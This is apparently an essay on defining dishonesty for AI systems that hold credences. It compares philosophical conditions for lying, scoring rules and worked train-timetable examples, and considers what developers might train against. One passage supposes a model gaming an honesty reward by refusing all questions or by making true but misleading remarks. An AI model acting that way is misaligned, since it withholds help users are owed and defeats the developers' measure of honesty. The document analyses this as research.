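# Defining dishonesty for AI systems whose beliefs are probabilities

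## Why yes-or-no definitions of lying fail for a system that holds probabilities

Philosophers usually define lying as asserting something one believes to be false. This definition assumes that a speaker either has that belief or lacks it. It fits language models badly because a model can assign some probability to each of several answers, and the answer it states may have a probability of 0.99, 0.6, or 0.2. To train models to be honest and test whether they are, developers have to decide how low a probability the model must assign to a claim before stating it without qualification counts as dishonest.

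### The traditional definition and its neighbours

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, on which a person lies when she tells someone else something she believes to be false and intends them to believe it. The condition that she believes the statement is false, known as the belief requirement, is the one that fails for a system that holds probabilities.

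Philosophers argue most about whether lying requires an intent to deceive. Isenberg and Primoratz defended the traditional definition, which requires it, and Williams, Mahon and Lackey kept the requirement in amended versions. Chisholm and Feehan, Fried, Simpson and Faulkner, among others, treat a lie as a breach of trust. Mahon, in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, traces how this group came to think a separate clause about intent redundant, because asserting something already invites the listener's trust, and an untruthful assertion abuses that trust. Carson, Sorensen, Fallis, Saul, Stokke and Shiffrin drop the intent altogether. Their standard case is a witness who seems to lie by giving false testimony out of fear of the defendant, without hoping or expecting that anyone in court will believe it. Neri Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, reports growing agreement that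 lying needs no intent to deceive. On nearly every view, a liar must at least assert a claim, *p*, and believe *p* to be false.

A speaker can deceive without meeting the conditions for lying. In an example from Marsili, a student tells the dean that the professor was sober during yesterday's lecture, hoping the dean will infer that the professor is not sober on other days. The remark is misleading, but most philosophers would not call it a lie, because the professor was sober and the student believes he was. An assistant could mislead in the same way by saying "The website shows a train at 23:40" when it has good reason to think the website is out of date.

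A speaker who says something false but believes it has made an honest error, not told a lie. Sartre's story *The Wall* illustrates how the traditional definition of lying depends on the speaker's belief rather than the facts. A prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing him to be somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, even though his statement was true. A minority of philosophers would also require a lie to be false. In work on AI, the same distinction separates lying from hallucination, the fluent production of false statements. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) treats a false answer as a lie only if the model knows the true one and has some incentive not to give it, and notes that people often confuse lying with hallucination. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting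 Latent Knowledge*, similarly distinguish a truthful answer, which agrees with the world, from an honest one, which reports the agent's own best guess.

*On bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988) made "bullshit" a technical term for speech that is indifferent to how things are. Frankfurt argued that a liar must think he knows the truth, because he is trying to steer the listener away from it. A bullshitter doesn't need to think he knows it. He says whatever suits his purpose and hides that he does not care whether it is true. Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable wherever circumstances oblige people to talk about things they know too little about, which fairly describes an assistant that must answer every question. Philosophers disagree about whether to classify bullshit as lying or as misleading. Indifference to the truth is different from uncertainty. Someone who still has doubts after checking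 three timetables cares about the truth, and a salesman may feel quite certain without having checked anything.

A yes-or-no account of belief has trouble describing an unsure speaker. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) builds a logical model of lying for artificial agents, but acknowledges that the model cannot represent someone who believes neither a sentence nor its negation, and therefore cannot represent bullshit.

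### Credence, and the attempt to turn it back into belief

Between believing a claim and believing its opposite there is a good deal of room. The usual way to describe it is with *credence*: the probability, from 0 to 1, that a speaker gives to a claim being true, or *c* for short. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim has a credence of 0.4 in its negation. In the Bayesian tradition, as Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, explains, the number measures how confident an agent is in one thing compared with others, and that confidence shows itself in bets and other choices. The scale from 0 to 1 is a convention; one could as well use 0 to 100. (Whether language models have credences in this sense is a separate question, and partly an empirical one.)

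Marsili observes in *Lying and Certainty* that the literature on defining lying generally considers only flat-out belief. An example from Marsili's *Immoral lies and partial beliefs* shows the problem. Kermit has a credence of 0.25 that there are chocolate cookies in the jar, and he tells Elmo that there are. Marsili takes this to be plainly a lie. But Kermit only thinks it probable that there are none, so the requirement that a liar believe his statement is false, read strictly, would not count this as a lie.

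The natural repair is to convert credences into beliefs with a cut-off. The *Lockean thesis*, which Richard Foley named after some remarks by John Locke, is the claim that it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to have a sufficiently high credence in it. Other writers also use the name for the simpler claim that belief is credence above a cut-off. Some versions use one cut-off for everything, and others vary it with the claim and the context.

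If the cut-off is 0.9, a speaker believes *p* when *c* is at least 0.9, believes *p* is false when *c* is at most 0.1, and has no belief either way in between. Under the belief requirement, only plain assertions made when *c* is at most 0.1 can be lies. Kermit is therefore not lying, and neither is a speaker at 0.15, who thinks the claim is nearly six times as likely to be false as true. If the cut-off is 0.7, both are lying, so the verdict depends on a number that the definition of lying does not supply.

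One could instead reword the requirement so that a liar is someone who asserts what she does *not believe to be true*. Shiffrin holds a similar view, that people who are agnostic about a claim and assert it without qualification are lying. The two wordings cover the same statements for a speaker who always believes either a claim or its negation. For a speaker with credences and a belief cut-off of 0.9, they differ on every claim with a credence between 0.1 and 0.9. The new wording would count her as lying if she asserted without qualification something she was 85% sure of.

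Cut-offs also give odd results when claims are combined, as they are in nearly every answer an assistant gives. If a system has a credence of 0.95 in each of ten independent claims, each claim passes a cut-off of 0.9. But a paragraph asserting all ten fails, because the system's credence that they are all true is about 0.6.

Schwarz has a more basic objection, which is that the ungraded word "belief" may not name any ungraded state. Nobody supposes that we have a state of simply desiring something in addition to our stronger and weaker desires, and he doubts that belief is different. Other philosophers insist that belief is real and does not reduce to credence. Neither view provides a cut-off. If Schwarz is right, the belief requirement needs a convention about how to use the word, and if his opponents are right, a developer needs a way to detect belief as well as credence.

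More recent proposals therefore work with credences directly. Marsili counts an assertion as insincere when the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true. Krauss (2017) asks whether the speaker expects the assertion to make a trusting listener's credence less accurate. *Gradual Lies* (2026) rejects Krauss's condition and makes lying a matter of degree, equal to the gap between the strength of the assertion and the strength of the belief.

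### The last train

A traveller asks an AI assistant when the last train leaves. The assistant has a credence of 0.6 that it leaves at 23:40. The other 0.4 covers everything else, such as an earlier last train because of engineering work. The traveller, who half remembers the timetable, has a credence of 0.5. The assistant replies with a plain assertion, meaning one without a hedge or stated probability: "The last train leaves at 23:40." The traveller trusts the assistant, so her credence rises to 0.9.

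It is unclear whether the reply is dishonest. The assistant thinks the claim is more likely true than false and has no motive to mislead anyone, but its reply leaves the traveller much more confident than it is. If the cut-off for belief is 0.55, the assistant believes what it said, but if the cut-off is 0.9, it has no belief on the matter. Checking when the train leaves doesn't settle the question, because an honest speaker can be wrong and a liar can be right by accident.

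The facts can still be used to check the credences themselves, in two standard ways. One is *calibration*, the agreement between probabilities and frequencies. If the assistant is well calibrated, about 60 in every 100 of the claims to which it gives 0.6 turn out true. Calibration is a property of a large set of claims, so a single reply about a single train can't be well or badly calibrated. It is also distinct from honesty. An assistant that is 90% confident of claims that hold only 60% of the time is badly calibrated, but it reports its credence faithfully if it says "90%". Another assistant might have perfectly calibrated credences but state every answer as a plain assertion, so its users can't tell the 0.6 answers from the 0.99 ones.

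The other check is a *scoring rule*, a formula for how far a credence is from the truth. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single yes-or-no claim, the score is the squared difference between the credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the train leaves at 23:40, the assistant's credence of 0.6 scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16; if it does not, the score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. Based on its own credence, the assistant should expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

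Now suppose the assistant announced 0.8 instead. Its expected score would be 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, which is worse. In general, a speaker with credence *c* who reports *r* expects a score of (*r* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*), which is lowest when *r* equals *c*. A scoring rule is called *proper* if reporting one's real credence gives the best expected score. With a proper rule, a developer can reward accurate numerical reports, and the model cannot expect to gain by shading them. But the assistant did not report a credence. It said "The last train leaves at 23:40", and someone has to decide what credence that sentence conveys before scoring it this way.

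### What a developer needs from a definition

Marsili notes that intuitions about intermediate credences tend to be weak, and suggests that lying may have no sharp boundary. A philosopher can accept that, but a developer still has to decide how to treat these cases, because training assigns a reward to every output, including a claim made with a credence of 0.6. The reward could fall steadily as the credence falls instead of being all or nothing, but it has to be defined for every credence from 0 to 1.

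The definition must also rest on things somebody can measure, and even the traditional definition makes this difficult. Friedl and colleagues point out that developers usually have no precise access to a system's beliefs. Current tests get round this by choosing easy material. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. For one of its tests, the researchers kept only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and took the correct answer as evidence of belief. This is reasonable evidence of which answer the model favours, but much weaker evidence of how strongly, since a model at 0.6 will often give the same answer as a model at 0.99. They also acknowledge a circularity, since showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says requires having already detected the lie by some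 means. Definitions that refer to the listener add more unknowns, namely the traveller's probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9.

The third worry is that the traditional definition allows evasion. It requires a statement, so nobody can lie by keeping quiet. This is a sensible account of the word, but it would be dangerous to use as a training target. A model that loses reward only for lies can get a perfect record by declining every question, or by making only true remarks that mislead. Silence would serve the traveller on the platform at 23:20 worse than an answer that included the assistant's probability of 0.6.

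A definition of lying can have two aims, which Marsili calls descriptive accuracy (matching what people ordinarily call a lie) and moral import (picking out what is wrong with lying). Most of the philosophical literature pursues descriptive accuracy. Someone could instead define a revised notion, "lying*", chosen for its moral usefulness whether or not it fits ordinary speech. Marsili allows that this would be coherent and possibly worthwhile, but says it is not the project philosophers of lying are engaged in. It is much closer to the project of a developer who wants to identify the speech worth training against.

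Marsili does not think the aims can be fully separated, though. If all lies are wrong in one distinctive way, then a definition that misses some lies must also miss what makes them wrong. The argument is valid, but a developer need not accept its premise. The harm in telling a traveller something as though it were certain, when one gives it a probability of 0.6, may have little in common with the harm in telling her something one is sure is false, and both may deserve a penalty. Descriptive accuracy matters again when the results are published. Readers told that a model "lies" in 3% of its answers will take the word in its ordinary sense, and they will be misled if most of those answers are overconfident claims about train times.

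## Choosing a credence below which a plain assertion is a lie

If a liar need not be sure that a claim is false, a definition of lying has to say how doubtful the speaker must be. Philosophers have given several answers, and an example in Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* shows where they differ. George, a political leader, tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction, without adding "probably" or "perhaps". Marsili varies how likely George thinks it is that the weapons exist.

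### Four conditions

If George is certain that there are no weapons, his credence in his statement is 0, and he is lying on nearly any account. If his credence is 0.75, he thinks the weapons probably exist, and Marsili says he is not lying. George sounds surer than he is, which is inaccurate and may mislead the journalist, but Marsili does not count misleading someone as lying.

If George's credence that there are weapons is 0.25, he thinks there are probably none. As with Kermit and the cookies, Marsili thinks George is obviously lying if he says there are weapons, but the traditional belief requirement, read strictly, does not count his assertion as a lie.

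The philosopher Thomas Carson suggested two replacements for the condition on a liar's state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them as the speaker "believes that p is false or probably false" and the speaker "does not believe that p is true". Marsili calls the first the strong insincerity condition and the second the weak one. Carson knew of no decisive reason to prefer either. His definition of lying also has other requirements, including that the speaker guarantee the truth of the statement.

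Under the strong condition, George is lying if his credence is 0.25 and "probably" means a probability of 0.75, a figure Marsili adopts only for the sake of argument. If his credence is 0.4, he thinks it 60% likely that there are no weapons. That falls short of "probably", so under the strong condition he is not lying. *Lying as a scalar phenomenon* (Marsili 2014) gives another case. Erwin asks Niels whether his cat is dead. Niels has a credence of 0.6 that it is, but answers "No". Marsili calls Niels a liar because he is inclined to think the opposite of what he says. If 75% confidence that a statement is false is enough for lying, it is hard to see why 70% or 60% should not be.

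Under the weak condition, George, whose credence is 0.4, and Niels are both lying. Marsili rejects this condition because speakers who think their claim is probably true would also be lying.

Marsili therefore proposes the *comparative insincerity condition*, on which a liar believes the claim is more likely to be false than true, so the speaker's credence *c* in it is below 0.5. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer express the condition this way in *Lying, more or less* for use in computer simulations. The table applies all four conditions to George. It assumes that a speaker believes a claim at a credence of 0.9 or above and believes it false at 0.1 or below.

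| George's credence that the weapons exist | Believes it false (traditional) | Believes it at least probably false (Carson, strong) | Does not believe it true (Carson, weak) | Thinks it more likely false than true (Marsili) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lie | lie | lie | lie |
| 0.25 | not a lie | lie | lie | lie |
| 0.4 | not a lie | not a lie | lie | lie |
| 0.5 | not a lie | not a lie | lie | not a lie |
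| 0.75 | not a lie | not a lie | lie | not a lie |

Changing the cut-off for belief would change the columns for the traditional and weak conditions, and changing the number assigned to "probably" would change the column for the strong condition. The comparative column uses neither number, which is an advantage for anyone who has to write the rule down.

### Indifference at 0.5

At exactly 0.5, George would think his statement as likely to be true as false. Marsili does not want to call him a liar, because the same rule would also count as liars people who have no idea whether what they say is true and say it for some other reason. Marsili gives the example of Nick, a politician who does not know what LGBT stands for. When a journalist asks for his opinion, Nick replies that LGBT rights are central to his party. He wants to seem informed and is not hiding anything he takes to be the truth,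 so Marsili classes his answer as bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, which can mislead without being a lie.

A speaker can also have a credence of 0.5 after weighing the evidence. Suppose a station clerk has checked two timetables, found that they conflict, and trusts them equally. He then tells a traveller flatly that the last train leaves at 23:40. Unlike Nick, he has thought about the matter and cares which timetable is right, so "bullshit" is the wrong word by Frankfurt's definition. "Guessing" is better, and Marsili uses it as an alternative for a speaker who is unsure whether it is raining in Madrid but says that it definitely is. Under the comparative condition, neither the clerk nor Nick is lying. Marsili also tried limiting the weak condition to speakers who had assessed the claim, which would make the clerk a liar but not Nick. He gave the amendment up because it still counted as lies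 statements that the speaker thinks probably true.

Shiffrin would disagree and call the clerk a liar, and so would Roy Sorensen, who defines lying as simply asserting what one does not believe. Trpin and colleagues side with Marsili and place agnostic assertions closer to bullshit than to lying. There is some evidence that people react differently to the two. PsyPost's *new psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* describes experiments in which participants trusted an average person most, a bullshitter less and a liar least. The researcher Petrocelli said the difference remained when the team controlled for how often the sources made false statements and defined each source's instructions explicitly. These results support keeping two categories, but they don't show which one the careful clerk belongs in.

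Under this exemption, a model with no relevant information about a yes-or-no question, and so a credence of 0.5 in each answer, could flatly state either one without lying. A developer who adopted the comparative condition would need another rule against that.

### Is the line arbitrary?

Marsili himself supplies the best argument against a numerical line, in a discussion of statements that are only partly true, such as "Donald is not bald" when Donald is nearly bald. If someone who takes the statement to be half true is lying, it seems reasonable to say the same of someone who takes it to be true to degree 0.51, then 0.52, and so on until every statement is a lie. Nobody can feel the difference between 0.49 and 0.51 either, and since lying is a conscious choice, Marsili thinks it odd for it to depend on a difference the speaker cannot notice. He raises the same doubts about partial belief.

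The comparative condition depends only on whether the speaker is more confident in the claim or in its negation, which a person can judge without putting a number on either. Marsili offers a second wording, that the speaker's confidence in the negation is stronger than her confidence in the claim, to avoid suggesting that all beliefs are estimates of probability. In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili speaks of credences "perceivably lower than 0.5", which leaves a range around 0.5 where it may be unclear whether someone is lying. Marsili regards this as a strength because our intuitions are also unclear there and become clearer as the credence moves towards 0 or 1.

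The same paper argues that the exact threshold matters less because lies vary in seriousness. On this view, lying is wrong because it breaks a norm of sincerity, which can be broken more or less severely. George does worse if his credence in what he says is 0 than if it is 0.4. If a speaker with a credence of 0.49 counts as lying, her lie is about as mild as a lie can be, so misclassifying her matters little. Krauss, in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, objects that a speaker at 0.51 can be blameworthy in just the way liars are. Marsili replies that, if we had to choose, the fact that she leans towards believing what she says would at least hint that she isn't lying.

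A threshold of 0.5 is less arbitrary than one of 0.25, because a claim becomes more likely than its negation when its credence passes 0.5, and nothing comparable happens at 0.25. This doesn't show that the change at 0.5 must be the morally important one. It is also unclear what "perceivably" could mean for an AI system. A developer might use measurement error instead. If a method estimates a model's credences to within 0.05, claims with estimated credences between 0.45 and 0.55 would go unclassified. That band would be a convention based on the method's precision, and a more precise method would narrow it.

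### A program that uses the weak condition

Some designers adopt a cut-off without deliberately choosing it. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, the 2026 logical model that cannot represent an undecided speaker, in effect uses Carson's weak condition. The program lists the facts each agent believes. An assertion is honest if its content follows from the speaker's list and dishonest otherwise. The program also treats anything missing from the list as false, a "closed-world" assumption common in logic programming.

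In the worked example, taken from Sartre's story, the prisoner's list places his comrade at his family's house. The program therefore classifies naming Madrid or the cemetery as dishonest, which is right because the prisoner thinks both answers are false. But if his list contained nothing about the comrade's whereabouts, the program would classify any place he named as a dishonest answer, even if it were a sincere guess. Its strict Kantian rule against lying would then forbid him to name any place.

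A designer who used such a system for an agent with credences would have to decide which claims go on the list. If only claims with a credence of 0.9 or above qualify, an assistant that asserts something at 0.85 counts as dishonest. If the designer lists every claim the agent thinks more likely than not, the system matches the comparative condition except at exactly 0.5. The logic is the same in both cases, so the cut-off is visible only in how the designer chose the claims to enter.

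### Questions with more than two answers

Most of Marsili's examples have only two possibilities. The weapons exist or they don't, and the cat is alive or dead. In such cases one answer always has a credence of at least 0.5, so a speaker can assert that answer plainly without lying.

Suppose the traveller asks which platform the train leaves from. The assistant has a credence of 0.4 in platform 1, 0.3 in platform 2, 0.2 in platform 3 and 0.1 in platform 4. Whichever platform it names, it thinks its answer is more likely to be false than true, so every plain answer is a lie under the comparative condition, even "platform 1". With *n* possible answers, the most likely one may have a credence as low as 1/*n*.

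In the case of Niels and the cat, Niels's credence in what he tells Erwin is 0.4, the same as the assistant's credence in "platform 1". But Niels withholds an answer he thinks is more likely, while the assistant gives the answer it thinks is most likely. The comparative condition can't distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the speaker's credence in the claim and treats all the alternatives as one. Under a *best-guess standard*, an answer is honest if the speaker thinks no other answer is more probable, so the assistant's answer would count as honest and Niels's would still count as dishonest.

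Marsili's condition still has something in its favour here. A traveller who hears "platform 1" will wait there, and the assistant thinks that is probably the wrong place. The assistant could instead have said that the train leaves from platform 1 or 2, which it believes with credence 0.7, or that the train does not leave from platform 4, which it believes with credence 0.9. Both credences are well above 0.5. However, these statements give the traveller less information, and a model trained on this rule might learn to prefer vague claims to useful ones.

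Marsili's definition applies only to genuine assertions, which commit the speaker to the truth of what she says. A student who ticks one of four boxes in an exam that doesn't penalise wrong answers arguably makes no such commitment, because everyone expects her to guess. Many tests of language models have the same format. A developer who applied the comparative condition to them would count some answers as lies when the model had only followed an instruction to choose.

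### Answers with many claims

The comparative condition has the same problem with combined claims as a cut-off for belief does. Suppose a speaker gives an answer made up of twenty independent claims and has a credence of 0.95 in each. The speaker's credence that all twenty are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the speaker thinks the answer is more likely than not to contain an error. Under the comparative condition, the answer is therefore a lie if it is judged as a single assertion, even though none of its individual claims is a lie. At 0.95 per claim, the credence in the whole answer falls below 0.5 once it contains fourteen claims.

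The obvious response is to judge each claim separately. People who write a long book usually expect it to contain a mistake, and nobody calls them liars for that. In the example, the speaker should expect one false claim in twenty, which is a good record. Judging whole answers would also encourage a model to give short answers even when the reader needs a longer one.

Judging claims separately requires dividing an answer into claims, though, and the way it is divided can change the result. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.6 that the last train leaves at 23:40 and, independently, 0.7 that it stops at every station. If the assistant states these in two sentences, both claims are above the threshold. If it says "The last train leaves at 23:40 and stops at every station", its credence in the whole sentence is 0.42, which is below the threshold. It would be strange if replacing a full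 stop with "and" turned an honest answer into a lie. A developer can avoid this by splitting joined claims before judging them, but someone has to choose the rules for splitting, and those rules become part of the definition of dishonesty.

Independence also matters. If the twenty claims all come from one timetable and are either all true or all false, the credence that all are true is still 0.95. If at most one of them can be false, the twenty 0.05 chances of error add up to 1, and the credence that all are true falls to 0. Judging a whole answer therefore requires knowing how the claims depend on each other as well as the credence in each, and the dependence is considerably harder to measure.

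### What people ordinarily call a lie

Marsili aims to match our ordinary concept of lying, so it is fair to ask how people use the word. Much of the experimental work is on the related question of whether a lie has to be false. Most philosophers say it does not. Turri and Turri (2015), in *The Truth about Lying*, tested this with stories about Jacob, whose friend Mary is wanted by the authorities. When federal agents ask Jacob where she is, he thinks she is at her brother's house, so he tries to deceive them by saying she is at the grocery store. He doesn't know that she really is at the grocery store.

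In the first experiment, with 170 participants, 78% judged that Jacob had lied (or had not told the truth, depending on the wording of the question), compared with 8% when he had tried to be honest and was mistaken. This fits the usual philosophical view, but Turri and Turri suspected that some people were answering from Jacob's point of view, or expressing disapproval in the only way a yes-or-no question allowed. In a second experiment, they gave 167 new participants four descriptions of what Jacob had done to choose from. When his attempt to deceive produced a true statement, 88% chose "He tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie", and 2 of 41 people said he had succeeded in lying. A third experiment asked 80 people whether Jacob "actually did lie" or "only thinks he lied". The share who said he actually did was 90% when his statement was false and 10% when it was true.

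Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann objected that these options were unnatural and pushed people to consider the facts. They concluded from their own studies that falsity is not part of the ordinary concept of lying. Turri and Turri responded in *Lying, Fast and Slow* with simpler questions, timing participants as they judged sentences such as "Samantha lied". The 47 people whose answers they analysed attributed a lie in 90% of cases when the deceptive statement was false and 59% when it was true, and took about a fifth of a second longer when it was true. In a further experiment, 125 people had to think for at least thirty seconds and expected to have to justify their answer. They attributed a lie in 94% of cases when the statement was false and 58% when it was true.

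Since a majority still called the true statements lies, the follow-up does not show that falsity is necessary for lying. Turri and Turri now think the best-supported reading may be that lying is a *prototype concept*, organised around typical cases. Falsity would then be central to the concept of lying but not required, just as flight is central to the concept of a bird even though penguins cannot fly.

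This dispute matters more for partial belief than for full belief. People who are certain a claim is false are usually right, so their lies are nearly always false. But if a well-calibrated speaker asserts many claims with a credence of 0.4 in each, about 40 in every 100 will turn out true. All 100 are lies under the comparative condition, though many ordinary people would hesitate to call the 40 true ones lies. Trpin and colleagues point out that such a speaker also has better excuses. They imagine a weatherman who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain and forecasts rain to keep the golf course empty. Sometimes it rains, and when it doesn't, he can say forecasting is hard. Their simulations suggest that such lies do more damage in the long run than outright ones, because the victim goes on trusting the liar.

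Trpin and colleagues predict that a vast majority of people would say the weatherman was lying, but they did not test this. The speakers in Turri and Turri's experiments simply "think" one thing and say another, so we cannot use those results to find the credence at which people stop seeing a lie.

*The importance of being earnest* did vary the speaker's evidence. In its story, Anna and Kate roll dice to decide who will drive home from a party. Sue sees Anna's roll and announces who will drive before Kate has rolled. Depending on Anna's total, the chance that Sue is right is 0%, 12.5%, 50%, 87.5% or 100%. In the three middle cases, Kate's roll then makes the statement true for some participants and false for others. The researchers recruited 1,364 people and analysed the answers of the 1,069 who passed all three comprehension checks. Each person answered one of six questions about Sue or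 her statement, either with yes or no or on a seven-point scale.

People judged whether the statement was true or correct, and whether Sue was right, by the outcome and ignored her evidence. Their ratings of how trustworthy Sue was, and how natural her statement was, rose steadily with the evidence. Their ratings of whether she was justified in saying it stayed comparatively low until the evidence neared 100%, then jumped. Even for naturalness and justification, people rated a statement that turned out true higher than an equally unsupported one that turned out false.

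None of the six questions asked whether Sue had lied, so the study cannot confirm or refute the comparative condition, though the results give that condition little support. The answers that depended on evidence either rose gradually or changed near certainty, and the researchers report no distinct change around 50%. With only five levels of evidence, they could easily have missed a small one. If people do treat 0.5 as a threshold, they probably do so only when deciding whether to use the word "lie", which no participant had to do.

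### The train at 0.6

The assistant's unhedged answer about the last train is not a lie under the belief requirement, Carson's strong condition or the comparative condition. It is a lie under the weak condition if belief requires a credence above 0.6, as it does on most proposals. Marsili would say that the assistant, like George with his credence of 0.75, overstates its confidence and may mislead, but does not lie.

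That seems right as a description of how we use the word, but it leaves out a lot as a standard for training. The comparative condition doesn't depend on how much the reply raises the traveller's confidence, and it would give the assistant no reason to answer differently with a credence of 0.6 than with one of 0.99.

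## Judging an assertion by the error the speaker expects it to cause

One can judge an assertion by how the speaker expects it to affect the listener's beliefs, instead of comparing her own credence with a fixed threshold. Krauss takes this approach because he thinks it explains why liars are usually to blame. People act on their beliefs to get what they want, and they tend to fail when those beliefs are inaccurate. A liar expects anyone who trusts her to end up with a less accurate credence in what she said, so she exposes that person to that risk.

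### Risk and the $100 theft

Suppose a speaker tells a friend that it won't rain. If she is sure it will, she expects him to go out unprepared and get wet. If her credence in rain is only 0.6, she still thinks he would do better to ignore her, though the risk is smaller. Krauss says the two assertions differ only in the size of the risk, and so only in how blameworthy the speaker is. But if a credence of 0.6 is too low to count as believing that it will rain, then under the belief requirement the first assertion is a lie and the second isn't.

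Krauss compares the belief requirement for lying to defining theft as taking property worth at least $100. Someone might ask why taking $40 shouldn't count too. There could be a practical reason, for instance if the law obliged the police to investigate every theft and small ones weren't worth investigating. Krauss doubts that philosophers have a comparable reason for drawing the line at belief. He concludes that either the belief requirement is wrong or lying isn't an especially interesting concept, and he gives up the requirement.

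This is a good argument against a cut-off at 0.1, or at any other credence chosen because it seems to amount to belief. It doesn't rule out every line on a continuous scale, and Krauss draws one himself, at the point where the speaker stops expecting to do harm. He also doesn't think it follows that lying comes in degrees. In *Three Essays on Applied Epistemology* (2019), he points out that stealing $100 may deserve more blame than stealing $1, but it need not be more of a theft.

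### The worse-off requirement

Krauss defines *epistemic damage* as how much less accurate a listener's credence becomes from trusting the speaker. *Expected epistemic damage* is the damage the speaker expects, calculated with her own credence. A liar who accidentally says something true does no epistemic damage, though she expected to.

Under the *worse-off requirement*, a person who asserts *p* is lying only if, supposing her audience trusts her about *p* at all, she expects more than zero damage to their credence in *p*. Krauss offers this only as a necessary condition, and he leaves open whether a liar must also intend to deceive. The requirement applies only to credence in the claim asserted. In Marsili's example, a student tells the dean that the professor was sober yesterday, expecting the dean to form a false belief about other days. The student isn't lying under this requirement,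 because he expects no damage to the dean's credence about yesterday.

Krauss's requirement concerns what the speaker thinks would happen if her hearers trusted her, so it can be met by bald-faced lies, which a speaker tells to people she knows won't believe her. For example, a frightened witness who gives false testimony may expect no one in court to believe him, but he thinks the jurors' credences would become less accurate if they did. *Gradual Lies* objects that bald-faced lies leave nobody worse off, so Krauss has to deny that they are lies. That would be right if the requirement concerned what the speaker expects to actually happen.

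### The midpoint between two credences

Krauss does not commit himself to a particular scoring rule. With the Brier score, the requirement becomes a simple formula. Let *h* be the listener's credence in the claim and *c*, as before, the speaker's. The speaker expects the listener to score (*h* − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*), just as if *h* were her own report, and the second term doesn't depend on the listener. If the assertion moves the listener from *h*₀ to *h*₁, the expected damage is therefore

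(*h*₁ − *c*)² − (*h*₀ − *c*)² = (*h*₁ − *h*₀)(*h*₁ + *h*₀ − 2*c*).

The speaker expects an assertion to increase the listener's error if it leaves the listener's credence further from the speaker's own credence, *c*, than it was before. When the assertion raises the listener's credence from *h*₀ to *h*₁, this happens exactly when *c* is below the midpoint of *h*₀ and *h*₁.

Krauss's main example against Marsili is a speaker with a credence of 0.51 who makes a plain assertion to someone with a credence of 0.5. The listener assumes that the speaker is much more confident than she is, and moves to 0.8. The speaker's credence is below 0.65, the midpoint between the listener's old and new credences, so she expects the assertion to do damage, in the amount of 0.29² − 0.01², or 0.084. Krauss blames her for that expected damage as he would a liar, although she is not lying under the comparative condition.

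The assistant's reply about the last train is very similar. It moves the traveller's credence from 0.5 to 0.9, so the midpoint is 0.7. The assistant's credence is 0.6, and the expected damage is 0.3² − 0.1² = 0.08. For this traveller, the damage at any credence *c* is 0.56 − 0.8*c*. It falls steadily, with no jump at 0.5, from 0.56 when the assistant is certain that the claim is false to 0.16 at a credence of 0.5 and 0 at 0.7. At 0.99 it is −0.23, so the assistant expects to help. Unlike the comparative condition, this measure gives the assistant a reason to treat an answer at 0.6 differently from one at 0.99.

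### The choice of scoring rule

Another common proper scoring rule is the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the listener gave to whatever turned out true. Information theorists call this surprisal. The LessWrong forum post *a criteron for deception* uses it to define a deceptive statement as one that the speaker expects to make the listener more surprised by the truth. The definition applies to all the listener's beliefs about the world, so it also covers misleading remarks that are literally true.

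With the logarithmic score, the expected damage is (1 − *c*) ln[(1 − *h*₀)/(1 − *h*₁)] − *c* ln(*h*₁/*h*₀). The credence at which the expected damage is zero rises from 0.70 under the Brier score to about 0.73 in the train case, and from 0.65 to 0.66 in Krauss's case. An assistant with a credence of 0.72 would expect to help the traveller by the Brier score and to harm her by the logarithmic score.

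The difference is much larger if the listener becomes certain. A listener with a credence of 1 in a false claim gets an infinite logarithmic penalty. So a speaker who is less than certain expects infinite damage, even if her credence is 0.99. Under the Brier score, the same speaker expects a benefit of 0.24 if the listener moves from 0.5 to 1. A developer who prefers the logarithmic score would have to assume that no user ever becomes certain.

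Krauss's argument depends on more than the one assumption he says it needs, that accuracy improves as a credence approaches the truth. Suppose we measured inaccuracy by the distance between the credence and the truth, without squaring it. The expected damage would then be (*h*₁ − *h*₀)(1 − 2*c*). For any assertion that raises the listener's credence, this is positive exactly when *c* is below 0.5, so the worse-off requirement would put the line where Marsili does. The reply about the train would have an expected benefit of 0.08 instead of an expected damage of 0.08.

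However, this measure isn't proper, because a speaker with credence 0.6 who used it would expect to be most accurate if she became certain. Krauss rules the measure out by also assuming that a rational speaker expects her own credence to be more accurate than any other she could adopt. The disagreement with Marsili about the speaker with credence 0.51 therefore depends partly on that assumption.

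### Benton's three cases

Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, gives three counterexamples. Each involves a speaker, A, who knows the credence of a listener, B.

In the first case, A is certain that *p* is true and B is certain that it is false. A tells B that *p* is false. A is as insincere as possible, so this looks like a lie. But B's credence in what A says is already 1 and can't rise, so the expected damage is 0 and the assertion fails the requirement.

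The second case is the same except that B has a credence of 0.9 that *p* is false, and A expects to raise it slightly. If B's credence rises to 0.95, the expected damage is now 0.95² − 0.9², or about 0.09. Benton thinks both assertions are lies if either is, since A is equally certain in both cases that the statement is false.

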